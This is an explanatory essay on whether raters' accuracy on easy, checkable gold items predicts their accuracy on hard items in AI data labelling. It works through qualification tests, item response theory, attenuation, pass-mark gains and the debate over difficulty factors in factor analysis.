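# Does Accuracy on Easy, Checkable Items Predict a Rater's Accuracy on Hard Ones?

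## Why are raters tested on easy questions, and what is inferred from the result?

Companies that build AI models pay people, called raters, to label data and judge what the models write. One rater might mark whether a comment is hateful, while another reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model on people's judgments of its outputs, so a rater's mistakes can affect the model's behaviour. Because nobody can recheck every judgment, employers tend to admit raters who pass a short test with known answers, and infer that they will also be accurate on questions the employer can't check against known answers. People make much the same inference about chess players, forecasters and doctors.

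*Generalist AI Trainer* (Charan, 2026) offered $100 an hour for rating AI answers on everyday topics and explaining which of two or more is better. Shortlisted applicants first take a short skills assessment. Suppose a similar test has ten items, each asking which of two short replies contains a plain factual error. An applicant gets nine right and is hired. Their first assignment is to choose the better of two long answers to a question about why a database loses records under heavy load. Both answers are fluent, and they recommend different repairs. The employer has no answer key, so the nine correct answers on the test are its only evidence that this judgment, or any later one, can be trusted.

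### Gold items and hidden checks

A gold item is one whose correct answer is already known to whoever set it. A qualification test is a set of gold items that a rater must pass before getting any work. Employers also hide gold items among the real work, since someone can try hard on an entrance test and slack off afterwards. The labelling company Appen describes both methods in *Quality Management*, a lesson for its clients. Newcomers take a quiz of only gold items, and those who pass receive pages of five to ten items, including one gold item they can't identify. If a rater's accuracy falls below the client's threshold, Appen removes the rater and replaces their judgments with someone else's. Some projects check more heavily. In *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019), at least a fifth of each rater's judgments were on gold items, and the researchers discarded all the work of anyone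 who failed more than a set share of them, such as 20%.

In *Method and System for Identifying and Maintaining Gold Units*, a patent application for Google, Dai and Brydon (2015) estimate a worker's accuracy from their score on gold items, so a worker who gets nine of ten right has an estimated accuracy of about 90%. They add that a platform can open more demanding tasks to workers who have done well on simpler ones.

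Ten items are very few to support the 90% estimate. A rater whose true accuracy on such items is 80% will still get nine or more right about 38% of the time. Using more items would make the estimate more precise, but it would still describe accuracy only on items like the gold ones, and the database question may not be like them at all.

### Why gold items tend to be easy

A gold item needs a known answer, and for difficult material that means paying an expert. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) lists this expense as a drawback of using gold items, along with the poor estimates that come from having only a few of them.

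The answer to a test question also has to hold up when raters contest it. Appen's *Test Question Best Practices* recommends items hard enough to test performance but "easy enough for those who are following the job instructions", and warns that Appen will automatically pause a job if too many people miss and contest its gold items. When clients choose items, Appen lets them skip any that would make poor test questions "due to subjectivity or difficulty". These rules are a reasonable way to treat raters fairly, but they also push difficult items out of the test.

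The cheapest gold items are those on which raters already agree. Dai and Brydon propose collecting about three answers to an ordinary item and promoting it to gold if the answers are unanimous and the workers have good records. They compute the confidence in a unanimous answer as 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)(1 − a₃), where each a is one worker's accuracy, typically taken from earlier gold items. Three workers at 90% give 0.999. But if a yes-or-no question is so difficult that all three workers are guessing, they will still agree one time in four. The formula will again give 0.999, though their shared answer will be right only half the time. The method relies on accuracy on earlier gold items carrying over to the new one. As a result, most of the difficult items never reach the gold set, because people disagree about them, and some that do may carry a wrong answer.

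The same application includes a rule for dropping items that are "too subjective". A yes-or-no item's score is twice the share of workers who gave the less popular answer, so it is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if they split evenly. A question of fact that 60% of workers get right scores 0.8, the same as a question of taste with a 60–40 split, so a strict threshold removes both.

Practitioners know about the problem. Appen's *How to* article on turning high-agreement items into gold items warns that these items are usually much simpler than the rest of the data. It recommends the method only for jobs that already have gold items of varied difficulty.

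Tests for raters don't have to be easy. For *MultiProSE* (2025), a dataset of Arabic texts labelled for propaganda, sentiment and emotion, researchers drew about 400 texts at random as gold items and had two language experts review the answers. Fifteen candidates took an exam on 100 of those texts. They had to score above 70% to pass, and the researchers selected the three best scorers. Because the texts were drawn at random, the exam should have contained roughly the same mix of easy and difficult texts as the job.

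*QuALITY* (2021), a reading-comprehension dataset, also tested whether raters notice that a question has no good answer, which the usual gold items leave out. Its qualification test had ten questions, two of them deliberately ambiguous, on a passage of about 3,000 words. To pass, a rater could miss no more than one of the clear questions, had to spot at least one of the ambiguous ones, and had to recognise at least half of the clear ones as clear, which stopped people from passing by flagging every question as ambiguous. Of the 148 people who took the test, 45 passed.

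### Four meanings of "hard"

In the simplest sense, an item is hard when few people answer it correctly. Its difficulty is the amount of ability it requires, where ability is the unobserved skill that raises a rater's chance of answering correctly. Researchers estimate difficulty from how often a given group succeeds, so it depends on the group. A question that most crowd workers get wrong may be routine for database engineers. Such a question still has a correct answer, so an employer can pay an engineer to answer it and then use it as a gold item.

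Other items are hard because competent people disagree about them. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, had raters label German TikTok comments for hostility to immigrants. One comment read, in translation, "the AfD is against criminal Ukrainians" (the AfD is a German political party). All six raters agreed that it referred to immigrants, but they split four to two on whether it portrayed them negatively. An expert then relabelled 120 comments without seeing the raters' answers. The expert agreed with the raters on 96.3% of the 81 comments where they had been unanimous, and with the majority on 71.8% of the 39 where they had split. With only one expert, we can't tell who was wrong, if anyone was, about the split comments where the expert and the majority disagreed. "Accuracy" on material like this often means only agreement with a majority, so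 a rater with an unusual but defensible reading will look inaccurate.

Answers to other questions, such as which of two research plans will work, can be checked only later. That is too late to help the person who needs the judgment now. An employer can test raters on old questions of the same kind, provided the raters don't already know how things turned out.

Finally, an item may be too hard for the rater who receives it, even if a specialist would find it simple. Contractors for GlobalLogic rate answers from Google's Gemini models. Android Authority, citing a December 2024 TechCrunch report, wrote that these reviewers had once skipped prompts that called for expertise they lacked, but that new rules told them not to skip such prompts and to rate the parts they understood. The rater with the database question is in this position. A test of everyday factual errors did not cover the knowledge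 the question needs.

### Rank, level and gain

"Easy scores predict hard scores" can also mean several things. It may mean that raters who do better than others on easy items also do better than others on hard ones, that a rater who is highly accurate on easy items stays highly accurate on hard ones, or that admitting only the good scorers improves the labels on hard items enough to justify the testing.

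Two imaginary raters show how far rank and level can come apart. All the items offer two choices, so blind guessing gets 50%.

| | Accuracy on easy items | Accuracy on hard items |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 98% | 60% |
| Rater B | 90% | 52% |

Rater A is more accurate on both the easy and the hard items, so the easy test ranked the raters correctly and the rank claim holds. But an employer who uses A's 98% on the easy items to predict accuracy on the hard ones will expect two errors in a hundred and get forty, so the level claim fails badly.

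The usual measure of the rank claim is a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two sets of scores move together. Each rater's scores on the easy and hard items are first converted to distances above or below the group's average, in units of that test's standard deviation (its typical spread). The correlation is the product of each rater's two distances, averaged over the group. It is positive if people who are above average on one test tend to be above average on the other. It reaches 1 when the points fall exactly on a rising straight line, and is near 0 when the scores have no straight-line relationship. Correlation therefore doesn't measure rank order directly, but it serves the same practical purpose. Psychologists use the term predictive validity for the correlation between a test score and the later performance it is meant to predict.

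The correlation between raters' scores on easy and hard items doesn't measure how accurate they are on the hard ones. In the table, both raters lose 38 points between the easy items and the hard ones. If every rater in a large pool lost exactly 38 points, the correlation would be a perfect 1, but the hard labels would still be poor. Conversely, if nearly everyone does well on the hard items, the labels are good even if the test hasn't separated better raters from worse ones.

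Gain takes more arithmetic, because it depends on what else the employer could do with the money. Suppose half the applicants are like A and half like B. Without a test, the average hard label is right 56% of the time; with a test that admits only the A's, 60%. If the employer instead has three randomly chosen applicants vote on each item, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 59% of the time. In that case, perfect screening improves accuracy slightly more than tripling the number of labels does. Whether that justifies the expense depends on what the test costs and how many labels each admitted rater goes on to produce. In the *QuALITY* case, raters earned $5 for completing the test and another $5 for passing, a total of $965, or about $21 for each person who passed. That is a trivial expense for a rater who stays for months but a considerable one for a rater who labels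 a dozen items. Hidden checks also have a running cost: if a fifth of judgments go to gold items, the employer pays for five judgments to get four new ones.

A pass mark also excludes people who could have helped. Ipeirotis (2011) objected that thresholds get decent, useful workers fired and give good workers no reason to do better than the minimum. The proposed alternative was to pay less for lower-quality work, based on how many workers of that quality are needed to reach the required standard.

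### Careless or unable

A rater may get an easy item wrong because they couldn't answer it or because they didn't try. Many checks are meant to catch only raters who didn't try. An attention check, for example, might ask for the third word on the page. As *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* points out, raters easily recognise such questions as checks, and someone can pass them all while doing the real task badly.

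Hakimi and colleagues saw both kinds of failure in a single recruitment round. To qualify, recruits rated 50 comments mixed with attention checks that told them which answers to select. The researchers dropped one recruit who passed only two of three checks. They dropped another who passed the checks but hardly agreed with anyone about which comments were negative. That recruit's average kappa was 0.13, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Inattention doesn't seem to explain the second case. The recruit could have lacked skill or had a different idea of what counts as hostile, and we can't tell which from the scores.

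Sometimes raters disagree because the question is poorly designed. In an earlier pilot, the same researchers asked ten other people whether each comment was anti-immigrant, and agreement was barely above chance, with a kappa of 0.175. After the researchers split the question in two, a new group reached an average kappa of 0.49 on the next 200 comments. The change of raters may explain some of the improvement, but it would have been a mistake to conclude that the first ten were bad raters.

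When raters report preferences, there may be no correct answer to test against, so employers can check little besides how careful the raters are. For the dataset described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), researchers used attention tests and asked for a written justification of 28% of the choices in the main phase. Over the whole project they removed more than 350 people, for reasons that included pasted text and suspected use of AI to write the justifications. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that multiple contractors working on OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for similar use of AI. This also undermines the inference from a qualification test, because a chatbot may have taken the test, or the person may have taken it honestly and then left the work to a chatbot.

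Carelessness and lack of ability can produce the same score on an easy test but very different work afterwards. A specialist might be able to get every easy item right and 90% of the hard ones, but pay attention only 80% of the time and otherwise pick at random between two choices. That specialist would score 90% on the easy items and 82% on the hard ones. A conscientious novice might also score 90% on the easy items but only 55% on the hard ones, so no pass mark on the easy test can separate the two. Repeated items help to expose the specialist, whose random picks will sometimes contradict each other. The *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (2025) included a duplicate recording in each batch for this purpose, alongside two gold ones. The novice may give the same wrong answer both times, so the employer needs hard items with known answers to catch the error.

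## If one skill governs both, how well should easy scores predict hard scores?

Easy scores should predict hard scores best when every rater tries equally hard and a single ability determines how well they do on both. Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that major exam publishers use, lets us calculate how good the prediction would be under those conditions. It would be good if the easy test were very long, but with only twenty items, chance obscures most of the difference between raters.

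### From ability to accuracy

A common IRT model gives the chance P that a rater answers an item correctly as

P = g + (1 − g) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the rater's ability and b is the item's difficulty. Both are on the same scale, which has its midpoint at 0 and in practice runs from about −3 to +3 (Baker, 2001, *The Basics of Item Response Theory*). The discrimination, a, sets how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes the item's difficulty. The guessing rate, g, is the chance that someone with almost no ability picks the right answer.

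*The Three-Parameter Model* (de Ayala, 2022) derives the formula by separating two ways a rater can get an item right. The rater may get it right through ability, with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))). If that fails, they may still guess correctly, with probability g. When ability θ equals difficulty b, the first probability is one half. On a two-choice item, where g is also one half, the rater is then right 75% of the time, with 50 points coming from ability and 25 from guessing.

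The model assumes that one number can describe each person's ability. Bo, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *An IRT forecasting model*, applied IRT to people predicting political events. They point out that IRT allows fair comparisons between people who answered different questions, as long as all the questions call for the same expertise. An employer who tests people on easy items and then assigns them hard ones relies on the same condition.

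Suppose a pool of applicants contains three levels of ability. A quarter of them are at −1, half are at 0 and a quarter are at +1. Every item offers two choices, so g is 0.5, and every item has a discrimination of 1. Easy items have a difficulty of −2, medium items 0 and hard items 1. The formula then gives these accuracies:

| Ability | Share of pool | Easy items | Medium items | Hard items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
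| −1 | 1/4 | 86.6% | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| 0 | 1/2 | 94.0% | 75.0% | 63.4% |
| +1 | 1/4 | 97.6% | 86.6% | 75.0% |
| Average | | 93.1% | 75.0% | 64.5% |

If every rater judged an unlimited number of items, luck would average out and each rater's score would equal the accuracy in the table. Scores on the easy and hard items would then correlate at 0.92. The correlation is below 1 because, although the raters rank in the same order on both, the gaps between them aren't proportional. On easy items, the weakest raters are 7.5 points behind the middle group and the best are only 3.6 points ahead of it. On hard items, the best are 11.6 points ahead of the middle group.

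So with perfect measurement, the rank claim would hold almost completely. The level claim is weaker because it also requires knowing the hard items' difficulty, b. If an employer knows that a rater's ability is 0 and an item's difficulty is 1, the formula gives an expected accuracy of 63%. But an employer whose hard items have no known answers can't estimate b, and so can't turn an easy score into an expected accuracy even if the model is exactly true.

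### What luck does to a twenty-item test

Real tests are short, so chance affects the scores. A rater with an ability of 0 will average 94% on easy items in the long run, but might get 17 or 20 right on a particular set of twenty. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between raters rather than chance.

In the example, the raters' long-run accuracies on easy items have a standard deviation of 4.0 percentage points. On a twenty-item test, chance adds a standard deviation of 5.6 points, which is the square root of the average of P(1 − P)/20 over the pool. Variances add, so the reliability is 4.0² / (4.0² + 5.6²), or about 0.34, and chance accounts for roughly two-thirds of the variance in scores.

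The scores on the job contain luck too. If the employer somehow had answers for 100 hard items that each rater had labelled, those scores would have a reliability of 0.67. When both sets of scores contain chance error, the correlation between them falls below the error-free value, an effect called attenuation. To find the observed correlation, multiply the error-free one by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

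0.92 × √(0.34 × 0.67) = 0.44

The correlation would be 0.92 between perfect measures, but it is 0.44 between the scores an employer could collect. It would be 0.34 with a ten-item test, like the one imagined for the database rater, and 0.64 with 100 easy items. A longer test helps, though each extra item helps less than the one before.

Researchers often run the calculation in reverse to estimate the correlation between the underlying true scores. Schumacker's *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* explains how to do this by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. Here 0.44 / √(0.34 × 0.67) gives 0.92. The correction helps show whether a low correlation comes from noisy measurement or a weak relationship, but it doesn't help an employer decide whom to hire, because the employer still has only the noisy score. The first of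 several cautions Schumacker lists from a 1996 article by Muchinsky is that correcting a correlation does not improve the test's predictive power.

It makes sense to correct only for luck in the hard score, though, because an employer cares about a rater's long-run accuracy on hard items, not their score on a particular 100 of them. This gives a correlation of 0.44 / √0.67, or about 0.54, between a score on twenty easy items and long-run accuracy on hard ones.

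Schumacker also quotes a 1971 rule that two tests measure the same trait if their corrected correlation is near 1. In the example, a single ability produced every score, yet the corrected correlation was only 0.92, so a value slightly below 1 is weak evidence for a second skill.

An applicant from this pool who gets all twenty easy items right can be expected to get about 69% of the hard ones right, compared with about 59% for an applicant who gets 17 right. The easy score therefore helps predict accuracy on hard items, but an applicant with a perfect easy score would still get about three in ten hard labels wrong.

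### Which items separate which raters

One problem with easy items is that good raters nearly always get them right. Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, explain why some exams choose each question based on the answers so far. If someone has answered many questions correctly, another easy one adds little information, because we already expect them to get it right. Similarly, a hard question adds little about someone who has been failing, because we expect them to get it wrong.

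IRT puts a number on this, the item information. It is the square of the slope of the accuracy curve at a given ability, divided by P(1 − P), the variance of a single answer. An item is therefore most informative about people for whom a small difference in ability changes the chance of success a lot. For people far above the item's difficulty, the curve has flattened out near 100%. For people far below it, the curve is flat near the guessing rate. For the model with guessing, the definition works out as

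I(θ) = a² × ((1 − P) / P) × ((P − g) / (1 − g))²

In the example, one easy item gives 0.083 units of information about a rater of ability −1, 0.049 about a rater at 0 and 0.022 about a rater at +1. A hard item gives 0.011, 0.042 and 0.083 at the same abilities. The easy item is almost four times as informative about the weakest raters as about the best, while the hard item is more than seven times as informative about the best as about the weakest.

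The standard error of the ability estimate is approximately one over the square root of the information summed across items. With twenty easy items, it is about 0.8 for a rater at −1 and about 1.5 for a rater at +1. Neighbouring groups in the example are only 1 apart, so such a test can give reasonable grounds for rejecting a weak rater but can hardly distinguish a good rater from an average one.

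Guessing makes all of this worse because it lowers the information an item gives about ability. Baker gives an example item with a difficulty of 1, a discrimination of 1.5 and a guessing rate of 0.2. For someone with an ability of 0, its information is 0.142, compared with 0.34 if nobody could guess. The proportional loss is greater with two choices. By the formulas de Ayala gives, a two-choice item with a discrimination of 1 has at most 0.09 units of information, compared with 0.25 for one that people can't guess. Its information also peaks at an ability about 0.48 above the item's difficulty, because many correct answers near the difficulty are still lucky guesses.

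Data from an ordinary exam show a similar pattern. de Ayala analyses 19,601 people's answers to five mathematics items. The easiest item, which 89% got right, correlated at only 0.25 with the score on the other four. The next easiest, which 64% got right, correlated at 0.44. The correlation then fell slowly as the items became harder, reaching 0.31 for the hardest, which 39% got right.

### Why hard gold items do no better here

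Easy items reveal little about good raters, but in the three-ability example, paying an expert to supply answers for a test of hard items would waste money. The last column of this table gives each test's correlation with scores on 100 hard items.

| Twenty-item test | Real spread (points) | Chance spread (points) | Reliability | Correlation with hard work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4.0 | 5.6 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
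| Medium | 8.2 | 9.5 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Hard | 6.8 | 10.6 | 0.29 | 0.44 |

The hard test uses the same kind of item as the job, so its error-free correlation with the job is 1, compared with 0.92 for the easy test. It also spreads the raters out more. But luck affects hard scores so much more that the hard test's advantage disappears. A rater with an ability of 0 gets a hard item right through ability only 27% of the time and by a lucky guess another 37% of the time, so more than half of their correct answers are luck. The same rater gets an easy item right 94% of the time, and lucky guesses account for only 6 of those 94 percentage points.

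Changing only the test, so that applicants write their own answers and nobody can score by luck, shows that guessing is responsible. The correlation with the two-choice job then rises to 0.55 for twenty easy items and 0.67 for twenty hard ones, while medium items reach 0.68. Without guessing, hard gold items predict much better than easy ones and about as well as medium ones.

The example may make hard gold items look worse than they are, because it gives every item the same discrimination, and in real exams hard items often discriminate better. De Ayala cites a 1975 finding that items with difficulties below about −0.5 almost never had a discrimination above 1, while those above 0.5 almost always did. In a US study of school pupils, de Ayala found that difficulty and discrimination correlated at 0.25 on the reading test and 0.59 on the mathematics test. If the hard items in the example had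 a discrimination of 2, scores on twenty of them would correlate at 0.58 with scores on a hundred other hard items, while scores on twenty easy items would correlate at 0.42 with scores on the same hundred. But exam writers select and revise their hard items, and an employer who collects difficult cases from the job may end up with items on which even able raters disagree.

The other feature is the guessing rate. Test-takers who don't know the answer rarely choose at random, and de Ayala notes that the estimated rate is typically below one over the number of choices because some wrong options are attractive. Similarly, if the wrong one of two fluent answers to a technical question is more polished, raters who can't judge the content might choose correctly less than half the time. Hard items would then separate skilled raters from unskilled ones better than the table suggests.

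Medium items are the best of the three tests in the example, and an employer can probably find reliable answers to them more cheaply than to the hardest items.

### How much a pass mark gains

A correlation of 0.44 is useful for some purposes, but the employer cares about how much the hard labels improve.

Suppose the employer requires at least 19 correct answers on the twenty easy items. About 23% of the raters at −1 pass, along with 66% of those at 0 and 92% of those at +1. Rejecting the 38% of applicants who fail raises the pool's average accuracy on hard items from 64.5% to 67.0%.

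Requiring a perfect score fails 69% of applicants and raises average accuracy on hard items among those who pass only a little, to 68.8%. Using better items helps even less. A test of twenty medium items with a pass mark of 15 rejects 40% of applicants and raises the average to 67.4%.

The gains are small mostly because of the mix of raters in the pool, rather than noise in the test. An employer who knew everyone's true ability and admitted the best 62% would reach only 68.1% accuracy on hard items, and the easy test achieves about 70% of that possible gain. The middle group makes up half the pool and gets only 63% of hard items right, and an employer who wants to keep most applicants has to keep many of these raters. To reach 75%, the employer would have to reject three-quarters of the pool without error.

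Three randomly chosen applicants voting on each hard item would be right about 71% of the time if their errors are independent. Voting requires three labels per item instead of one, but it is more accurate than screening with any test described here, except perfect knowledge of the top quarter. In the earlier two-rater example, perfect screening was slightly more accurate than voting. Which method is more accurate depends on how much raters differ on the hard items, which can't be determined from a score on easy items.

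The pass mark also affects which items are worth using. Lord (1953), in *Optimum Level of Item Difficulty*, reported general agreement that, for a test with a single pass mark, the best write-in items are those that people exactly on the borderline get right half the time. Lord warned that many people misread this as a rule about percentages of applicants, and would select the top 25% by using items that 25% of applicants get right. Two-choice items should be easier because people can guess the answer. Whatever its discrimination, a two-choice item gives the most information about people who get it right about 81% of the time. To separate raters at +1 from those at 0, an employer would put the borderline at 0.5, and the best difficulty would be 0.02, almost the same as that of the medium items.

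### Aptitude items and college grades

The designers of the best-known examinations face a similar choice, since they can concentrate items at a middling difficulty or spread them from easy to hard. *The Relationship Between Item Difficulty and Test Validity and Reliability* (Myers, 1955) compared the two approaches using 1,600 first-year students at twelve liberal arts colleges in the United States, who had all taken the same test of verbal and mathematical aptitude. Myers made two matching sets of 24 items from the test, using only items that between 40% and 74% of people had answered correctly. He made two other matching sets of 24 from items outside that range, half of them easy and half hard in each set.

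Myers measured reliability as the correlation between matching sets within each college. To measure predictive validity, Myers correlated students' total scores on each matching pair with their average grades. The middling sets had an average reliability of 0.69, against 0.63 for the mixed sets, a statistically significant difference. But they did not predict grades significantly better. The average correlation with grades across all the sets was 0.50.

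Attenuation explains how both results can be true. By a standard formula for the effect of lengthening a test, the reliability of the 48-item totals is about 0.82 for the middling items and 0.77 for the mixed ones. Since the correlation with grades depends on the square root of reliability, the two correlations should differ by less than 3%, or roughly 0.51 against 0.49. Twelve colleges are too few to detect a gap that small. The study is therefore good evidence that the mix of difficulties made little practical difference on a test of this length, but it does not rule out a small difference.

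Brogden (1946) had reached a similar conclusion by calculation in *Variation in Test Validity with Variation in the Distribution of Item Difficulties*. For tests of conventional length with similar content throughout and a symmetrical spread of difficulties, changing the spread hardly altered the test's correlation with a perfect measure of the ability. It affected reliability more.

Both results are more reassuring for someone designing a long exam than for an employer who tests raters on easy items. Half of the items in Myers's mixed sets were hard, so the study did not test easy items alone. It also did not measure accuracy on hard items directly, because it used college grades, which depend on steady work and many different skills.

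In contrast, *An Empirical Comparison of Three Distributions of Item Difficulty* found that tests with items concentrated at one difficulty tended to be more reliable than tests with a wider spread, and to correlate more strongly with instructors' total grades. But when the items correlated highly with each other, a wider spread of difficulties gave better predictions. That makes sense, because closely related items at one difficulty keep dividing people at the same point.

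Raters' two-choice items are far from that situation. In the three-ability example, any two medium items correlate at less than 0.04 because luck has so much effect on a single answer. Concentrating the items at medium difficulty therefore improves prediction. Scores on twenty medium items correlate at 0.53 with accuracy on the hard work, compared with 0.43 for scores on ten easy and ten hard items combined.

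## Do hard items measure the same skill as easy ones?

The three-ability example assumed that hard items need more of the same ability as easy ones. If they need a different ability, scores on easy items will predict scores on hard ones less well than the formulas suggest, and a longer test won't fix that. In 1941 J. P. Guilford analysed a hearing test and concluded that easy and hard versions of a single task can measure different abilities. Later psychologists showed that the statistics alone can produce such a result. Still, some hard items do need a different skill, and on a few of them the raters who do best on easy items may do worst.

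### Guilford's three factors

Guilford used factor analysis, which describes the correlations among many scores in terms of a few unobserved variables called factors. It treats each score as a sum of the factors, weighted by numbers called loadings, plus a part unique to that item or test. If one factor accounts for everything the scores share, the correlation between any two of them equals the product of their loadings. For example, items with loadings of 0.8 and 0.5 would correlate at 0.4. If the observed correlations don't fit that pattern, the analyst adds a second factor, then perhaps a third, until little remains unexplained. The analyst then decides from the loadings what each factor represents, if anything.

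Guilford found three factors in the Seashore test of pitch discrimination, in which people hear two tones and judge whether the second is higher or lower (quoted in Bond, 1994, *Too Many Factors in Factor Analysis?*). The ten subtests differed only in the gap between the tones, which ran from 30 cycles per second down to 0.5, so they might well have yielded a single factor. Loadings on the largest factor fell steadily as the subtests got harder. Another factor had its strongest loadings at gaps of 2 to 5 cycles per second, and the third at gaps of 5 to 12. Guilford could not explain the factors but accepted the hypothesis that they were distinct abilities. If the same is true of rating work, a test that differs from the job only in being easier could still partly measure the wrong ability.

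### A ceiling on correlations

Six months later, Ferguson (1941) argued in *The Factorial Interpretation of Test Difficulty* that unequal difficulty is enough to create extra factors, because the more two items differ in difficulty, the lower their maximum possible correlation.

To see why, score each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The ordinary correlation between two such items, known as phi (φ), is

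φ = (B − E × H) / √(E(1 − E) × H(1 − H))

where E is the share of people who pass the easy item, H the share who pass the hard one and B the share who pass both. B can't be larger than H, because everyone who passes both has passed the hard one. Setting B equal to H gives the ceiling:

φmax = √( H(1 − E) / (E(1 − H)) )

Suppose 95% of people pass the easy item, 30% pass the hard one, and everyone who passes the hard one also passes the easy one. The ceiling on the correlation between the two items is √(0.015 / 0.665), or about 0.15. Out of 100 people, 30 pass both items, 65 pass only the easy one and 5 fail both. The two items rank people perfectly consistently, but nearly everyone passes the easy one, so knowing that someone passed it raises their estimated chance of passing the hard one only from 30% to 32%.

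With more items, this ceiling can make one ability look like two. The next table gives the correlations among four items when anyone who passes an item also passes every easier one.

| Pass rate | 95% | 90% | 40% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| 90% | 0.69 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| 40% | 0.19 | 0.27 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.80 | 1 |

The two easy items correlate strongly with each other, as do the two hard ones, but the correlations between easy and hard items are weak. A single factor can't produce this pattern. If it did, each correlation would be the product of the two items' loadings, so the product of the two strong correlations (0.69 × 0.80 = 0.55) would equal the product of two of the weak ones (0.19 × 0.22 = 0.04). Factor analysis would therefore need at least two factors, one of them a difficulty factor, even though we built the data from a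 single ability.

Ferguson suggested making all the tests in a battery about equally difficult. That avoids the problem, but it doesn't help someone who wants to compare easy items with hard ones.

The ceiling matters less for raters than these figures suggest. McDonald (1967), in *Nonlinear Factor Analysis*, points out that Ferguson's argument assumed a perfect scale, in which nobody passes an item after failing an easier one. Two-choice answers are far from a perfect scale. In the three-ability example, the correlation between one easy item and one hard item has a ceiling of 0.37 but is only about 0.02. Two studies from 1958, by Dingman and by Comrey and Levonian, seemed to contradict Ferguson, but McDonald suggests that their data may have been far from a perfect scale.

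### Changing the correlation

Wherry and Gaylord (1944), in *Factor Pattern of Test Items and Tests*, argued that phi was the wrong correlation because items can share the same content and still differ in difficulty. They recommended the tetrachoric correlation, which assumes that a person answers an item correctly when a continuous quantity underlying that item, normally distributed across people, exceeds the item's threshold. The tetrachoric correlation is the correlation between two items' underlying quantities that would produce the observed numbers of people passing both items, only one, or neither. For the items with pass rates of 95% and 30%, the tetrachoric correlation is 1, while phi is 0.15.

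Guessing can badly distort the tetrachoric correlation. Suppose the same 100 people answer the same two items in a two-choice format, and anyone who doesn't know an answer guesses. On average, 97.5% now pass the easy item, 65% pass the hard one and 1.25% fail both. The correlation drops from 1 to about 0.16, though nobody's knowledge has changed. Carroll (1945), in *The Effect of Difficulty and Chance Success on Correlations between Items*, proposed correcting the table for chance first. If people guess blindly between two choices, only a quarter of those who know neither answer will fail both items. So if 1.25% failed both, 5% knew neither, and the corrected correlation is 1 again. But this correction needs the right guessing rate, which is hard to know when some wrong answers are more tempting than others.

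Tetrachoric correlations have other weaknesses. Hattie, in *Methodology Review*, notes that a table of them estimated from a sample often contains a combination of values that no set of real variables could produce. Critics also doubted that many tests meet the assumption of a normal distribution.

Bond, who favours a form of IRT called the Rasch model, used Ferguson's argument to suggest that Guilford's three factors were three levels of difficulty within one ability. But Bond did not reanalyse the data, and Hattie's account implies that Guilford had already used tetrachoric correlations, so the ceiling on phi can't be the whole explanation. Wherry and Gaylord held that items don't measure a single ability if difficulty factors appear even with tetrachoric correlations. That conclusion is too strong for a two-choice test like Seashore's, where guessing could have distorted the correlations.

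### Curves that look like extra skills

McDonald traced difficulty factors to the curved relationship between ability and scores. Ordinary factor analysis assumes that scores rise in a straight line with each factor, but IRT curves flatten at both ends. In the three-ability example, the middle group's accuracy is 2 points above the midpoint between the weakest and strongest groups on easy items, exactly at the midpoint on medium items, and 2 points below it on hard items. A straight-line analysis needs a second factor to fit this curvature. That factor's loadings would be negative on easy items, zero on medium items and positive on hard items (or the reverse), so it would look like a separate skill for hard items.

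*The Factorial Analysis of Multiple Item Tests* (1944) had already derived a spurious factor of this kind for tests with many items and given a transformation to remove it. McDonald then found one in real data from Raven's Progressive Matrices, where people choose the missing piece of a pattern. The loadings followed the subtests' average scores, and the factor corresponded to the curved term in a model with a single ability. Hattie describes Lam's 1980 analysis of the same test, in which one factor with a curved term fitted much better than two straight-line factors.

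A factor whose loadings follow difficulty can still be real, as McDonald and Ahlawat argued in a 1974 simulation study that Hattie found convincing. They also showed that straight-line relationships produce no spurious factors, so curvature causes these factors rather than difficulty itself.

Strong curvature is likely in pitch discrimination. Carroll (1990), in *Estimating Item and Ability Parameters in Homogeneous Tests*, suggested that accuracy might fall steeply with difficulty in sensory tasks like this one, and more gradually in tests of vocabulary or historical facts. Steep curves come closer to a perfect scale, so a single ability to hear pitch could easily have looked like several. Guilford's factors are therefore weak evidence for separate abilities, though McDonald allowed that easy and hard pitch judgments might really differ in kind.

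IRT avoids the problem of curvature by fitting a curve to each item instead of a straight line. The Rasch model that Bond recommends is a simple version that assumes every item has the same discrimination and nobody guesses. It places all the items on a single scale, whatever their difficulty. But a model with one ability will produce estimates of one ability even if the raters have two, so the analyst also has to check how well it fits. Hattie reviewed many ways to do this and thought the most useful might be to examine the residuals, the differences between the actual answers and the model's predictions. The model should at least let items differ in discrimination, and for two-choice items it should also allow for guessing.

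Even a perfect scale doesn't prove that the items need only one skill. Hattie describes ten items that test different abilities, each suited to a different school grade from 1 to 10. If an average pupil from each grade took the test, the ten pupils would probably form a perfect scale, because children in higher grades have generally learned more of everything. A pool of raters ranging from beginners to senior engineers could produce the same pattern. Among the engineers alone, answers to the same items might show that some people know databases and others know networks.

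### When hard items need something new

A method that works on easy items sometimes fails on harder ones. For example, if a question asks how many of each animal Moses brought aboard the Ark, most people answer two, although the Ark was Noah's. Answering from the gist of a question usually works, but not here. Koriat (2017), in *Can People Identify “Deceptive” or “Misleading” Items*, describes an experiment in which people noticed the error more often when the question was in a hard-to-read font. One explanation is that the font made them read more carefully. A rater may likewise do well on short replies by asking whether each one sounds right, but need to check a long technical answer step by step. An easy test can't show whether the rater knows how to do that, or whether they will make the effort.

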